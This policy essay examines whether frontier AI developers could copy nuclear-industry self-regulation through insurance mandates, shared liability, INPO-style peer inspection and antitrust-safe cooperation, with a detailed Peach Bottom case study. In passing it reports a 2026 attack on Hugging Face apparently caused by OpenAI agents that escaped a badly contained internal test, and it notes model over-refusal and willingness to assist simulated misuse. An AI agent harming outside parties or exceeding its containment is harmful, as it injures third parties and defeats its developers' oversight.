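Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a developer against a catastrophe for up to a few hundred million dollars, charging 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured. At that rate, $300 million of coverage would cost $18 million to $30 million. Nuclear sites pay 0.3 percent for their liability insurance. Insurers would probably refuse to sell coverage much above $500 million.

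### Trout's plan for compulsory insurance

Trout's 2024 paper proposes three liability rules for AI developers, borrowed from nuclear law. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not also sue the cloud company or the business that used the model. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would also have to buy insurance.

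The argument for making insurance compulsory rests partly on the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth, and the developer that moves fastest may similarly be the one that most underestimates the danger. Compulsory insurance makes even an optimistic company pay a premium this year against a remote and uncertain loss.

The 2024 paper stressed that developers could not afford to pay for a catastrophe, but by 2025 Trout had changed position. The later article puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion. It finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that sum themselves, that smaller start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money. These estimates were made when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, a small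 fraction of what many on Wall Street expected by September 2026. Developers have other reasons to neglect rare disasters, including competition for customers and the cost of safety research that rivals can copy.

The 2025 plan covers only the few frontier developers and certain named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of insurance, with no exclusion for attacks on infrastructure or for biological weapons. The plan would also forbid developers to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Otherwise, Google and Microsoft could insure themselves, and no outsider would have a financial reason to examine their safeguards.

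Few insurers would sell such a policy, so under the plan the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, as the utilities did with NEIL. If they didn't, it would make insurance companies form a pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which would charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent accidents. In a mutual, developers would vote for the board, share one another's insured losses and perhaps lend engineers to inspect other members.

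This is the closest AI counterpart to NEIL and INPO together. But the shared loss would be small compared with the disasters the mutual is meant to prevent. If a developer with $2 billion of insurance caused $100 billion of damage, its rivals would share 2 percent of the cost through the mutual. Annual premiums and inspections might still change their behaviour, but the fear of having to pay for a rival's accident would add little incentive.

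### Friedman's plan for sharing the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a more direct method. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on US state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims of a bankrupt insurer. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

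In a hypothetical industry, four developers, A, B, C and D, account for 45, 27, 18 and 10 percent of the risk. D causes $60 billion of damage and can pay only $10 billion. The others divide the remaining $50 billion in proportion to their risk. The last column of the table shows what each would pay if all four shared the damage from the first dollar, which is closer to the nuclear rule.

| Developer | Share of the industry's risk | Pays under Friedman's plan | Pays if all share from the first dollar |
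|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $25 billion | $27 billion |
| B | 27% | $15 billion | $16.2 billion |
| C | 18% | $10 billion | $10.8 billion |
| D | 10% | $10 billion, all it has | $6 billion |

Suppose a safeguard at D would reduce the yearly chance of this accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Under Friedman's plan, it would be worth $25 million a year to A, $15 million to B and $10 million to C, so all three would have good reason to send someone to inspect D. The plan also avoids the moral hazard of the nuclear pool, because D must exhaust its own money before the others pay. The safeguard would therefore be worth $10 million a year to D, the same as if nobody shared its losses. If all four shared losses from the first dollar, it would be worth only $6 million to D.

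Friedman doubts that this rule is always wise, because a bankrupt developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might go to a less careful company. The law could make the others contribute earlier and treat their payments as loans that the developer must repay. Friedman also argues that any remaining moral hazard is useful, because developers who think a rival has become more reckless have more reason to put pressure on it. That is true only if they can find out what the rival is doing and have some means of stopping it.

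The plan works less well when the largest developer has the accident. If A causes $500 billion of damage and pays $300 billion, D's share of the remaining $200 billion would be about $36 billion. D has only $10 billion, so it would go bankrupt because of an accident at a company many times its size. And because D can never lose more than $10 billion, it has less reason to watch A than it would if it could pay its full share.

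Trout thinks that collective liability may not be enough to make developers cooperate, and cites the utilities' inaction between 1975 and 1979. Their inaction is a weak test of Friedman's plan, because they were liable for only a few million dollars per reactor, far less than the billions in the example. Timing is a more serious concern. Like the retrospective premium, Friedman's charge falls due only after a disaster, so executives who consider a disaster unlikely can ignore it.

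Friedman expects developers to protect themselves by forming mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The mutuals could charge riskier members more and offer extra insurance to those that meet higher safety standards. If that happened, the two plans would lead to much the same institution.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

An insurer can reward careful companies only if it can tell which ones are careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that it could do so in frontier AI. Their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws on cyber insurance, which should have rewarded companies for protecting their computers. As Trout summarises their argument, insurers struggle to judge an individual company's technical risk, so they rely on facts that are easy to check, such as its size and industry.

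Schwarcz and Wolff also found that cyber insurers sometimes reduced their customers' liability while making harm more likely, by hiring lawyers who hid damaging information. Hiding the cause of a breach may save the insurer money in court, but it also keeps other companies from learning how to prevent similar breaches. INPO also keeps its reports from the public, but it shares the lessons with every plant.

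Trout replies that insurers have tools besides price. They can refuse to insure a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers did with companies that let people log in with only a password. Even a crude premium based on size would make it more expensive to deploy a dangerous system widely. And strict liability would reduce the benefit of hiding carelessness, because victims would no longer have to prove that a company was careless.

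Nuclear insurance seems to show that insurers can price a very rare disaster. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected one core-damage accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 analysis of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

This example is less convincing in hindsight. Roughly a hundred reactors have operated in the United States since 1981. At the insurers' rate, about ten of them should have suffered core damage by now, but the country has had no accident like Three Mile Island in that time. Perhaps reactors became much safer, or perhaps the insurers were too pessimistic. Either way, their estimate predicted the following decades poorly, and AI is changing much faster than reactors did.

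Insurers do worse with dangers they have not thought about. Before September 2001, they usually included terrorism in American commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with risks they recognise, even uncertain ones. This ability would help with disasters AI researchers already describe, such as an attack on a power grid, but not with kinds of failure nobody has imagined.

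### Proving who caused the damage

An AI accident can be harder to trace to a company than a reactor meltdown, where everyone knows who owns the reactor. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had not looked, or had not disclosed what it found, Hugging Face might have found it difficult to prove that OpenAI's agents were involved.

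The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, defends its model bill by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only the developer has access to the evidence. Kierans and colleagues also think that secrecy about testing and safeguards makes it hard to establish who is liable. Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still need evidence that its model caused the harm.

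That may be impossible when agents from several developers interact. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many such harms without significant changes to the law. Friedman accepts that the shared plan also depends on courts finding the first developer liable. If they rarely do, the other developers will rarely have a shortfall to pay and will have little reason to worry about the first developer's conduct.

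A fund could pay victims without settling which developer was to blame. The United States has a similar fund for oil spills, financed largely by a fixed tax on each barrel. But careful and careless companies pay the same tax, so Trout expects such funds to create the worst moral hazard and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation.

### Losses beyond any company's assets

Some disasters would overwhelm any pool. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and AI could help someone release a worse virus. By Trout's figures, American property and liability insurers together had only about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital. If companies shared the cost of such a disaster, victims would receive more and the industry would have more to lose, but the public would still bear most of the cost.

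Trout would have the government insure these larger losses and charge developers in advance. If the government offers help without charging, developers may expect a rescue and take less care. That risk grows as officials come to see AI companies as vital to the economy and national security.

Reactor owners' liability is instead capped at about $16 billion per accident. As Kierans and colleagues observe, a cap on liability does not limit the harm. Victims or taxpayers bear any costs above the cap, and the owner pays no premium for that part of the risk. A cap therefore works as a subsidy, and it benefits the most dangerous activities most.

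Trout (2024) argues that a cap on liability is defensible because bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If the law sets the cap well above what a company could pay and requires the company to insure up to that amount, victims receive more than they would without the scheme. Without a cap, premiums might be prohibitive. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that it would mainly reduce how much AI they develop.

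The defence works for a start-up but not for a rich company. If a start-up has $1 billion, a $20 billion cap with compulsory insurance lets its victims collect far more than the company has. Google could pay $20 billion itself, so the same cap would protect its shareholders, saving the company as much as $80 billion in a $100 billion disaster. If the chance of such a disaster were one in a thousand each year, the cap would be worth up to $80 million a year to Google. To avoid giving rich companies this benefit, legislators would have to set the cap far above what insurers could cover.

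Friedman's plan does not depend on insurers in the same way, but without a cap on liability, one disaster could bankrupt several developers at once, so they would have good reason to lobby against the plan. Reactor owners would not build until a law limited their liability, and the same law later made them share liability for each other's accidents. AI developers have built their industry without such a limit, and no court has yet made any of them pay for a catastrophe.

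## Can companies discipline their rivals?

A utility that would suffer from a rival's accident still needs a way to make the rival change. The nuclear industry relied mostly on embarrassment. INPO told a company's chief executive what was wrong, then told the other chief executives. This could work, but it was slow. At the Peach Bottom plant, INPO criticised the owner for more than two years, and the top executives left only after the NRC had shut the reactors. AI developers have tried a few parts of this method, but they have stronger reasons than the utilities had to keep rivals out.

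### How criticism reaches a chief executive

INPO aims its criticism at the top of a company. After an evaluation, the chief executive hears the findings in person, with the managers responsible for the plant in the room. James Ellis described this practice in 2010 to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in testimony that Stoneturn Consultants reproduce. That summer he had also written to all the chief executives about a worrying trend in plant events and asked each to reply with specific actions.

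The utilities' chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says that INPO shows them a ranking from best to worst in a closed session. Those near the bottom have to explain to the others what went wrong and what they will do about it. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. He said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately."

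Morris was recommending INPO to the oil industry, so he had no reason to dwell on its failures. But his comparison with the coal units is still informative, because it concerns his own attention rather than INPO's results. A chief executive with dozens of power plants can easily leave one to subordinates, and the meeting made that uncomfortable.

INPO did not grade plants at first, but peer inspection was not enough until companies could see how they compared. Ellis said that after about five years of evaluations, some members were plainly not responding to the findings. A group of senior executives led by Lee Sillin, a former chairman of Northeast Utilities, recommended blunter reports and a numerical grade for each plant.

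Members also help one another. In 2006, Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana had trouble controlling its nuclear reaction and had to cut power and shut down several times. A River Bend employee phoned Ed McVey, an engineering manager he had met on an industry committee. McVey worked for Exelon, a competitor, but he spent a week at River Bend with his superiors' full support, and the plant adopted his suggestions over the following year. Such help makes criticism easier to accept, and a struggling company can no longer use a lack of expertise as an excuse.

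If a plant doesn't improve, INPO comes back sooner than usual and sends small teams to check progress between evaluations. Its next steps are a private meeting with the chief executive, an appeal to the board and, finally, suspension. INPO has no legal power to close a reactor, but World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut a plant, or delay starting one, until they had fixed a safety problem.

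### Peach Bottom

INPO tried nearly every one of these steps on Philadelphia Electric, which ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter of January 1988, which the utility's president, John Austin, forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). The letter gives INPO's side, but Austin accepted in his covering note that the company had responded inadequately to both INPO and the NRC.

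In December 1984, INPO's team found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer. Supervisors were unwilling to correct their staff, and plant managers believed headquarters would overrule them if they tried. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. Pate wrote to Everett that standards there were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter afterwards. In April 1986, a small team checked on progress, and Pate travelled to Philadelphia to meet the two executives privately.

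The NRC was pressing the company too. By its own later account, it fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for repeated errors by licensed operators, and its most senior staff official wrote to Everett. The agency's chairman met Everett privately that November. INPO had inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised its grade to 4.

Late that year, the company hired six engineers from General Electric, the reactors' designer, to work alongside the operators on shift and make them more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to management, without result, and then went to the NRC. NRC investigators then confirmed that operators had slept on duty, played video games and at times left the control room unattended, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors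 to shut down.

In April, Everett asked INPO for help, and it formed a panel of five advisers from the industry. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without reviewing it properly with the panel. In August, Pate told a committee of directors that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed, and that any improvements were unlikely to last. An NRC official telephoned a panel member to complain that the plan blamed the operators for everything, and the panel member passed this on to the company. Three days later, its managers again told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble was mainly at the plant, and the commissioners didn't accept it.

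INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 that autumn. At an exit meeting in October, Everett asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, the chief operating officer resisted showing INPO the company's internal investigation, and relented only after a long phone call from Pate. The investigation file included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

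Pate wrote to the directors' committee on 11 January 1988. He called the conduct at the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed headquarters for tolerating low standards. Operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their posts or faced other measures, but he could find nobody at headquarters who had faced any consequence. He warned that operators at other plants would conclude that the company had scapegoated the crew.

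Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. Five days later he resigned, according to TMIA, a campaign group whose chronology of the case draws largely on press reports. On 7 March, the company elected a new president and a new head of its nuclear operations (Philadelphia Electric Company's *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer* (1988)). The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) adds that Everett was to retire, which he did in April. In August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine until then, and the company decided not to contest it (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). The NRC did not approve a restart until April 1989. By then, a company spokesman said, the shutdown had cost $300 million.

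### Who forced the executives out?

Trout, citing Rees's book, writes in a footnote that INPO "orchestrated the firing" of a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. The pages he cites cover Peach Bottom, but Pate's letter does not fit that description. Pate openly asked the company to show the letter to the NRC's chairman and two of its senior officials, and the company itself sent it to the agency. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, and to the plant's other owners, which were also utilities, and enclosed a copy for every director.

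An earlier private tip is possible, since INPO's advisers and NRC officials were in contact during 1987. But in the one such call Pate describes, the information went from the NRC to the industry. The record shows that INPO put a company in a position where it could hardly refuse to hand over the criticism, so "leaking" is a poor word for what happened. "Firing" is also too strong, because one man resigned and the other retired, although both very probably left under pressure. Ellis testified that in one notable case a board had changed its company's leadership in response to INPO's concerns. He did not name the company, but his description fits this case.

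The dates suggest that neither INPO nor the NRC would have achieved this alone. INPO had used private letters, private meetings and its lowest grade for more than two years before the NRC's shutdown, and the same executives had stayed in charge. The shutdown made delay very expensive, but the executives were still there nine months later, when Pate wrote to the directors. Austin resigned 23 days after the date of the letter.

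The NRC put the most pressure on the company, because only the NRC could stop the reactors from earning money. It had also rejected the company's excuses in September, so INPO was not alone in blaming headquarters. INPO contributed by telling the directors, with several years of evidence, that the people they employed to solve the problem were causing it. This mattered because a board can dismiss a regulator as hostile more easily than it can dismiss the rest of its industry.

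Neither of them discovered the sleeping operators. INPO had noticed weak supervision from the start, but Pate's chronology does not mention its inspectors ever catching anyone asleep, and INPO raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. Six outsiders who worked the same shifts as the operators found out, and they could do something about it only because they had a regulator to call.

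### Should the grades be public?

INPO originally sent each evaluation report to the whole industry. It later sent each report only to the utility it had evaluated, and Ellis said people then discussed their problems more openly. INPO fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its assessments private, and won in 1993.

People inside the industry have argued for more openness. The Sillin group wanted INPO to name both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn Consultants, this was the group's only recommendation that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council's committee also wanted someone to name the chronic poor performers. Stoneturn Consultants think INPO won't have its full power over members until its conclusions are public, though they would have the owners publish them rather than INPO. They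 ask why the public can't see the assessments when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already can.

At Peach Bottom, secrecy kept information about the plant from both its neighbors and the state. In January 1986, people living near the plant had no official way to learn that INPO had just given it the lowest possible grade. Even after the shutdown, Pennsylvania's governor could not persuade the company to release the information he wanted. In September 1988 his administration ordered the company and INPO to hand over their files. The company appealed, and TMIA records that the state got access only through an agreement in February 1989, two months before the NRC approved the restart.

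The need for candour is a good reason for INPO to keep interviews and detailed observations private, but a much weaker reason to hide a single number that sums up hundreds of observations. That number already matters to the company, because NEIL considers it when setting premiums. Ellis described this arrangement with approval and did not suggest that it had stopped people from talking.

If publishing a low grade could bring down a company's share price, its lawyers would contest every low grade, and inspectors might start to give fewer of them. INPO could reduce this problem by telling the company and its peers the grade at once and publishing it a year later, when the company has had time to fix the faults and the public can see whether it did.

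AI developers would have an extra reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. But they start with less trust, and secret grades from a body that three competitors founded would do little to reassure outsiders.

### What AI developers have tried

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to peer review in the summer of 2025. Each ran its safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, as much as 70 percent of the time in some tests. OpenAI's own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

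This was more open than anything INPO does, because anyone could read each company's assessment of its rival's product. But the testers examined only the product. They did not see how the other company's staff contained dangerous experiments, guarded model weights or decided whether a model was ready for release. INPO's inspectors spend most of their time on the equivalent practices at nuclear plants. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 began in a badly contained internal test, so similar testing of OpenAI's released models would not have exposed the weakness.

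The 2025 tests also depended on goodwill. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its models and accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but it was free to decide otherwise. Neither company committed to repeating the tests on a fixed schedule, and the promises made in 2026 mostly involved outside evaluators and auditors instead of rivals. Musk's suggestion that companies review one another's models before release would go further than the 2025 tests, since each developer would have to show competitors a product they had never seen.

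Employees put pressure on developers from inside. In July 2026, AI company employees addressed the speed of development in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei published his essay on the same theme. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a similar warning a few days later.

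AI developers have reason to listen to their employees, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. Employees also see things that a visiting inspector would miss, as the General Electric engineers did. But employees mostly influence their own employer. A worried researcher at one company has no standing to demand changes at another, and if the most worried people resign, their old company has fewer internal critics.

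Outsiders have begun to rank AI developers. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades leading companies on their published policies and their answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. These grades are public, unlike INPO's. However, the graders cannot inspect the companies or interview their staff, so a developer can improve its grade by publishing a better document. A low grade also does not affect a developer's insurance or its right to operate.

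### Could the rest of INPO's method work?

The first step would be easy to copy. An evaluator could present its findings to a developer's chief executive in front of the staff responsible. If the chief executive ignored the findings, the evaluator could take them to the board committee promised under the White House Accord. A closed meeting would not be hard to arrange either, since the Accord's six signatories have already agreed to meet regularly, but they have no common set of grades to discuss.

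The small number of companies helps in some ways. Victor argued in the Los Angeles Times that a consortium of just a few firms could control most of the frontier market. A few chief executives can also meet in one room, where none of them can avoid attention. But borrowing inspectors from other members is a problem when there are so few. In 2010, an INPO team could borrow inspectors from 25 utilities besides the one it was inspecting. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only members, every borrowed inspector would work for one of two direct competitors. A harsh report might be honest, or it might be an attempt to delay a rival's product, and that doubt would give the inspected company an excuse to ignore it.

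A ranking also means less when there are only three companies. It puts one first and one last whether all three are careful or none is. Grading each company against a fixed standard would avoid this.

#### Trade secrets

Utilities had little to hide from one another, because they mostly bought their reactors from the same few manufacturers. An AI developer's advantage over its rivals lies largely in how it trains its models, and an inspector from a rival company who learned a useful method would still know it after returning to work. INPO forbids members to use its reports for competitive gain, but that rule is easier to follow when the reports cover maintenance backlogs and valve repairs than when they cover training methods.

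Some safety practices are harder for rivals to share than others. Developers could compare how they report incidents, screen new staff or prevent any one employee from releasing a model while giving away almost nothing of commercial value. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more sensitive, since a test that shows what a model can do may also show a rival what is worth building. Methods of making models behave as intended are even harder to share, because they often make the product better too. A peer review that began with the least sensitive practices would leave out some of the most important questions, but it would cover the containment failures of 2026.

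#### Scarce experts

By 2010, more than 13,000 industry employees had served on INPO's evaluation teams. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend staff in this way, because few would part with key employees or risk losing intellectual property. He thinks enough top engineers care about keeping AI under control to staff a separate inspectorate, if it pays them well.

Permanent inspectors would solve the staffing problem, but lessons would spread more slowly because the inspectors wouldn't return to a rival company with better habits. Their knowledge would also become outdated quickly, because methods in the field change every few months. And a chief executive may find it easier to dismiss a professional inspector than a respected peer who runs a similar business. Former employees of the developers might be a reasonable compromise, provided they had given up their shares in the companies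 they inspect.

Embedded evaluators avoid some of these difficulties because they stay inside one company, but Victor thinks they lack the independence they need. Outsiders without authority had trouble at Peach Bottom, where the operators resented the General Electric engineers, kept one of them away from the reactor controls and laughed a quality inspector out of the control room. Pate thought the resentment had probably made the operators' behaviour worse. He also criticised the company's plan to keep adding independent monitors, because managers who expect someone else to catch mistakes may feel less responsible for preventing them. The White House Accord, with an internal team, an outside assessor and a board committee, could have the same weakness if the engineers who build the models treat safety as the monitors' job.

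#### No penalty for leaving

Philadelphia Electric's executives argued with INPO, ignored its panel and tried to withhold documents, but they did not leave. A utility outside INPO cannot get the property insurance the NRC requires. An AI developer that disliked its grade could leave a voluntary body at once and lose only some goodwill. Victor warns that a few reluctant companies could undermine rules meant for everyone in an industry as competitive as AI.

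The threat of expulsion is weak too. INPO could suspend one of its 26 members and carry on. If a three-member body expelled one of its founders, it would lose a third of its members and probably most of its claim to speak for the industry, and the member that behaved badly would know this.

Insurers could make leaving expensive, as NEIL did, and so could large customers. If banks and government departments bought AI systems only from members in good standing, a developer would hesitate to leave. But any penalty strong enough to keep companies in would also hurt companies that the body refused to admit, which raises antitrust concerns.

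### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, notably those that fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most other cooperation by whether it harms competition more than it helps.

Antitrust law leaves competitors considerable room to work together on safety. They can normally share information about accidents and security threats, pay for joint research and write technical standards. They must not exchange prices or product plans in the process, or use a standard to shut out a rival without good reason. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection, including lower damages if they lose a case, as long as they notify the authorities and follow open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. This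 protection does not extend to their member companies. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop anyone else from suing.

An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, a court could well treat the delay as a limit on output. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Amodei's second step, coordination on the pace of progress, would therefore need great care or the government's permission, while peer review of safeguards is fairly safe in law.

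Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. According to Taha, Gomez does not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but objects over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting." Other small developers fear that self-regulation will put them at a disadvantage. This fear is plausible, because a test that costs $5 million is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up.

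Victor's argument for starting small partly answers this objection. He thinks success probably requires as few companies as possible at first, with others joining later. The planners of the new standards body also expected to begin with the most capable models, so most small developers would have nothing to pay. A group that imposes costs only on its members gives outsiders an advantage, which is unusual for a cartel.

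The reply holds only while membership is optional. Once customers or insurers insist on the body's approval, its founders can decide who may compete with them. INPO has that kind of power over utilities, but the power has caused little trouble, partly because most utilities did not compete for customers when they founded INPO. An AI body would need to give smaller developers a vote on the standards, charge them according to their size and let them appeal to someone outside the industry. Gomez's three questions would be a fair test of whether it did.

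Trout suggests that a legislature could remove much of the legal risk by requiring developers to carry insurance and encouraging them to form a mutual insurer. They could then cooperate on safety with government approval and some protection from antitrust suits. American law already lets competitors lobby together for such a law, even one that would restrain all of them. Developers who fear the legal risk of agreeing among themselves to slow down may therefore lawfully ask Congress to require it.

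## How much depends on the threat of government regulation?

The government supported nuclear self-regulation through its power to write stricter rules if the industry failed to act and its power to punish a single utility that ignored its peers. These powers work differently, though writers on INPO often treat them as one. The threat of new rules affects a whole industry and lasts only until the government writes the rules or gives up on them, while the power to punish affects one company at a time and can be used repeatedly.

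In December 2026, American AI developers have reason to fear both new laws and sudden punishment. But neither depends much on how careful the developers are, so self-regulation gives them little protection.

### What the NRC could do to a utility

The NRC's strongest power was its control of licences. After Three Mile Island, it issued no new operating licences until February 1980, which was expensive for any utility with a reactor nearly ready to run. A company that had borrowed $1 billion at 15 percent would have owed $150 million a year in interest while the plant stood idle. The NRC could also shut down a working reactor, as it did at Peach Bottom after the owner's executives had resisted INPO for more than two years.

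The NRC could also threaten new rules. Federal regulation had mostly left utilities to organise and manage themselves. According to the National Academies panel, the NRC studied utilities' organisation and management in the early 1980s and considered stricter regulation, while the industry built up its own programmes. The NRC then did less in the areas the industry had taken on, and the panel asked whether this was wise.

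### The bargain over training

The dispute over training illustrates both powers. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act, signed in January 1983, gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations "or other appropriate Commission guidance" on training at nuclear plants. According to the agency's own history, *Training and Qualification*, NRC staff proposed a binding rule in February 1984 under which each utility would work out what every job required and the NRC would judge whether the utility's training was good enough.

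INPO had started accrediting training programmes the previous August and wanted the NRC to wait before issuing a rule. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, said a rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". Another industry representative feared that utilities would settle for satisfying the NRC instead of aiming higher. *Is self-regulation possible?* (1982) had raised a similar concern, that the NRC's increasingly detailed rules were shifting responsibility for safety from the utilities to the agency.

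The commissioners sided with the industry by three votes to two, according to *Nuclear Worker Training* (Lochbaum, 2016), a critical account published by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Victor Gilinsky, one of the dissenters, was also angry that the industry had pressed for weak requirements on operators' experience. He concluded that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

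In return, the utilities promised to have ten training programmes at each of 61 sites ready for accreditation by the end of 1986, as NRC's *The 2-Year Evaluation on Implementation of the Commission Policy Statement* records. Congress kept up the pressure too. In January 1985, Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a national academy to train nuclear workers.

In February 1985, the commissioners unanimously approved a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation. Chilk (1985), in *Staff Requirements*, sent the text to the NRC's staff. The main terms were:

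- The NRC would write no new training rules for at least two years, as long as INPO's programme produced results and the NRC could monitor it.
- NRC staff would observe INPO's visits and the accrediting board's meetings, and would continue to examine operators themselves.
- The NRC would generally not cite a utility for training violations if it was making a reasonable effort and corrected them promptly.
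- The NRC could still punish wilful violations, order changes and suspend licences.

The NRC postponed its new rules without abandoning them, and it kept its power over each utility. It also gave each one a reason to take part, because a utility that made no effort would lose the lenient treatment.

INPO then moved quickly, and by early 1986 it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites, about a fifth of the total. Its president, Zack Pate, warned that INPO would publicly name utilities that missed their deadlines, although it has always refused to publish plants' grades. In the autumn of 1985, INPO and an industry committee asked the NRC to stop auditing programmes that INPO had accredited, but the agency went ahead with its next audit.

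The timing suggests that the threat of a rule sped up accreditation. The threat did not create accreditation, since INPO had accredited its first five programmes six months before the NRC's staff made their proposal. But INPO began that work after Congress had ordered the NRC to act, so even the early programmes were accredited under some government pressure.

### When self-regulation is worth the cost

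Suppose a law would cost a company $200 million a year, and the company thinks Congress is 60 percent likely to pass it. If the industry regulated itself, the chance would fall to 35 percent. That 25-point drop would save the company an expected $50 million a year, so it would accept a self-regulation scheme that cost it $30 million a year but reject one that cost $60 million.

In general, let *C* be the cost of self-regulation to the company, *R* the cost of government regulation, *p₀* the chance of regulation if the industry does nothing and *p₁* the chance if it regulates itself. The company accepts self-regulation when

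*C* < *R* × (*p₀* − *p₁*).

This leaves out other benefits, such as fewer accidents. The table applies the formula to four situations, with the law still costing $200 million a year and self-regulation $30 million.

| Situation | Chance of regulation if the industry does nothing | Chance if it regulates itself | Expected saving | Does the company accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident has just happened | 60% | 35% | $50 million | Yes |
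| Politicians have lost interest | 10% | 5% | $10 million | No |
| Congress will act whatever the industry does | 95% | 90% | $10 million | No |
| The government punishes careful and careless companies alike | 50% | 50% | Nothing | No |

A high chance of regulation is therefore not enough. The company must also believe that it can lower the chance by behaving well.

The second situation illustrates Gunningham and Rees's argument, as reported by Trout, that self-regulation lasts only if the threat of government action persists. An industry may organise in the months after a disaster, but it has to pay for inspectors every year. Once politicians lose interest, each company has less reason to keep paying.

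A campaign group helped maintain the threat of regulation over nuclear training. The NRC was satisfied with its policy statement and renewed it with small changes in 1988. Public Citizen, founded by Ralph Nader, sued because it thought the law required binding rules. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993. INPO has continued to operate for more than thirty years since then, but always with the NRC's licensing power behind it. According to E&E News, the NRC is now cutting its oversight at the direction of the White House, which may show how well INPO works with a weaker regulator.

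Evidence from outside nuclear power also suggests that the threat of regulation matters. A UK government review discusses the threat of state regulation if an industry fails to improve, but warns that schemes and industries differ too much for easy generalisation. edie's *The role of self-regulation* reports an argument that the most effective schemes have come closest to having real sanctions, either their own or the threat of regulation. It also advises against relying mainly on voluntary measures where a catastrophe is possible.

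The formula also leaves out a free-rider problem, because companies decide separately whether to take part. If five companies contribute equally to lowering the chance of regulation by 25 percentage points, each one's participation lowers it by five points. Those five points are worth $10 million to a company, but taking part costs it $30 million, so each would prefer that only the other four take part. A government can solve this by sparing only the companies that take part, as the NRC did with its lenient enforcement. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* similarly argues that, in the chemical industry, willing companies may cooperate only if someone forces the free riders to join them.

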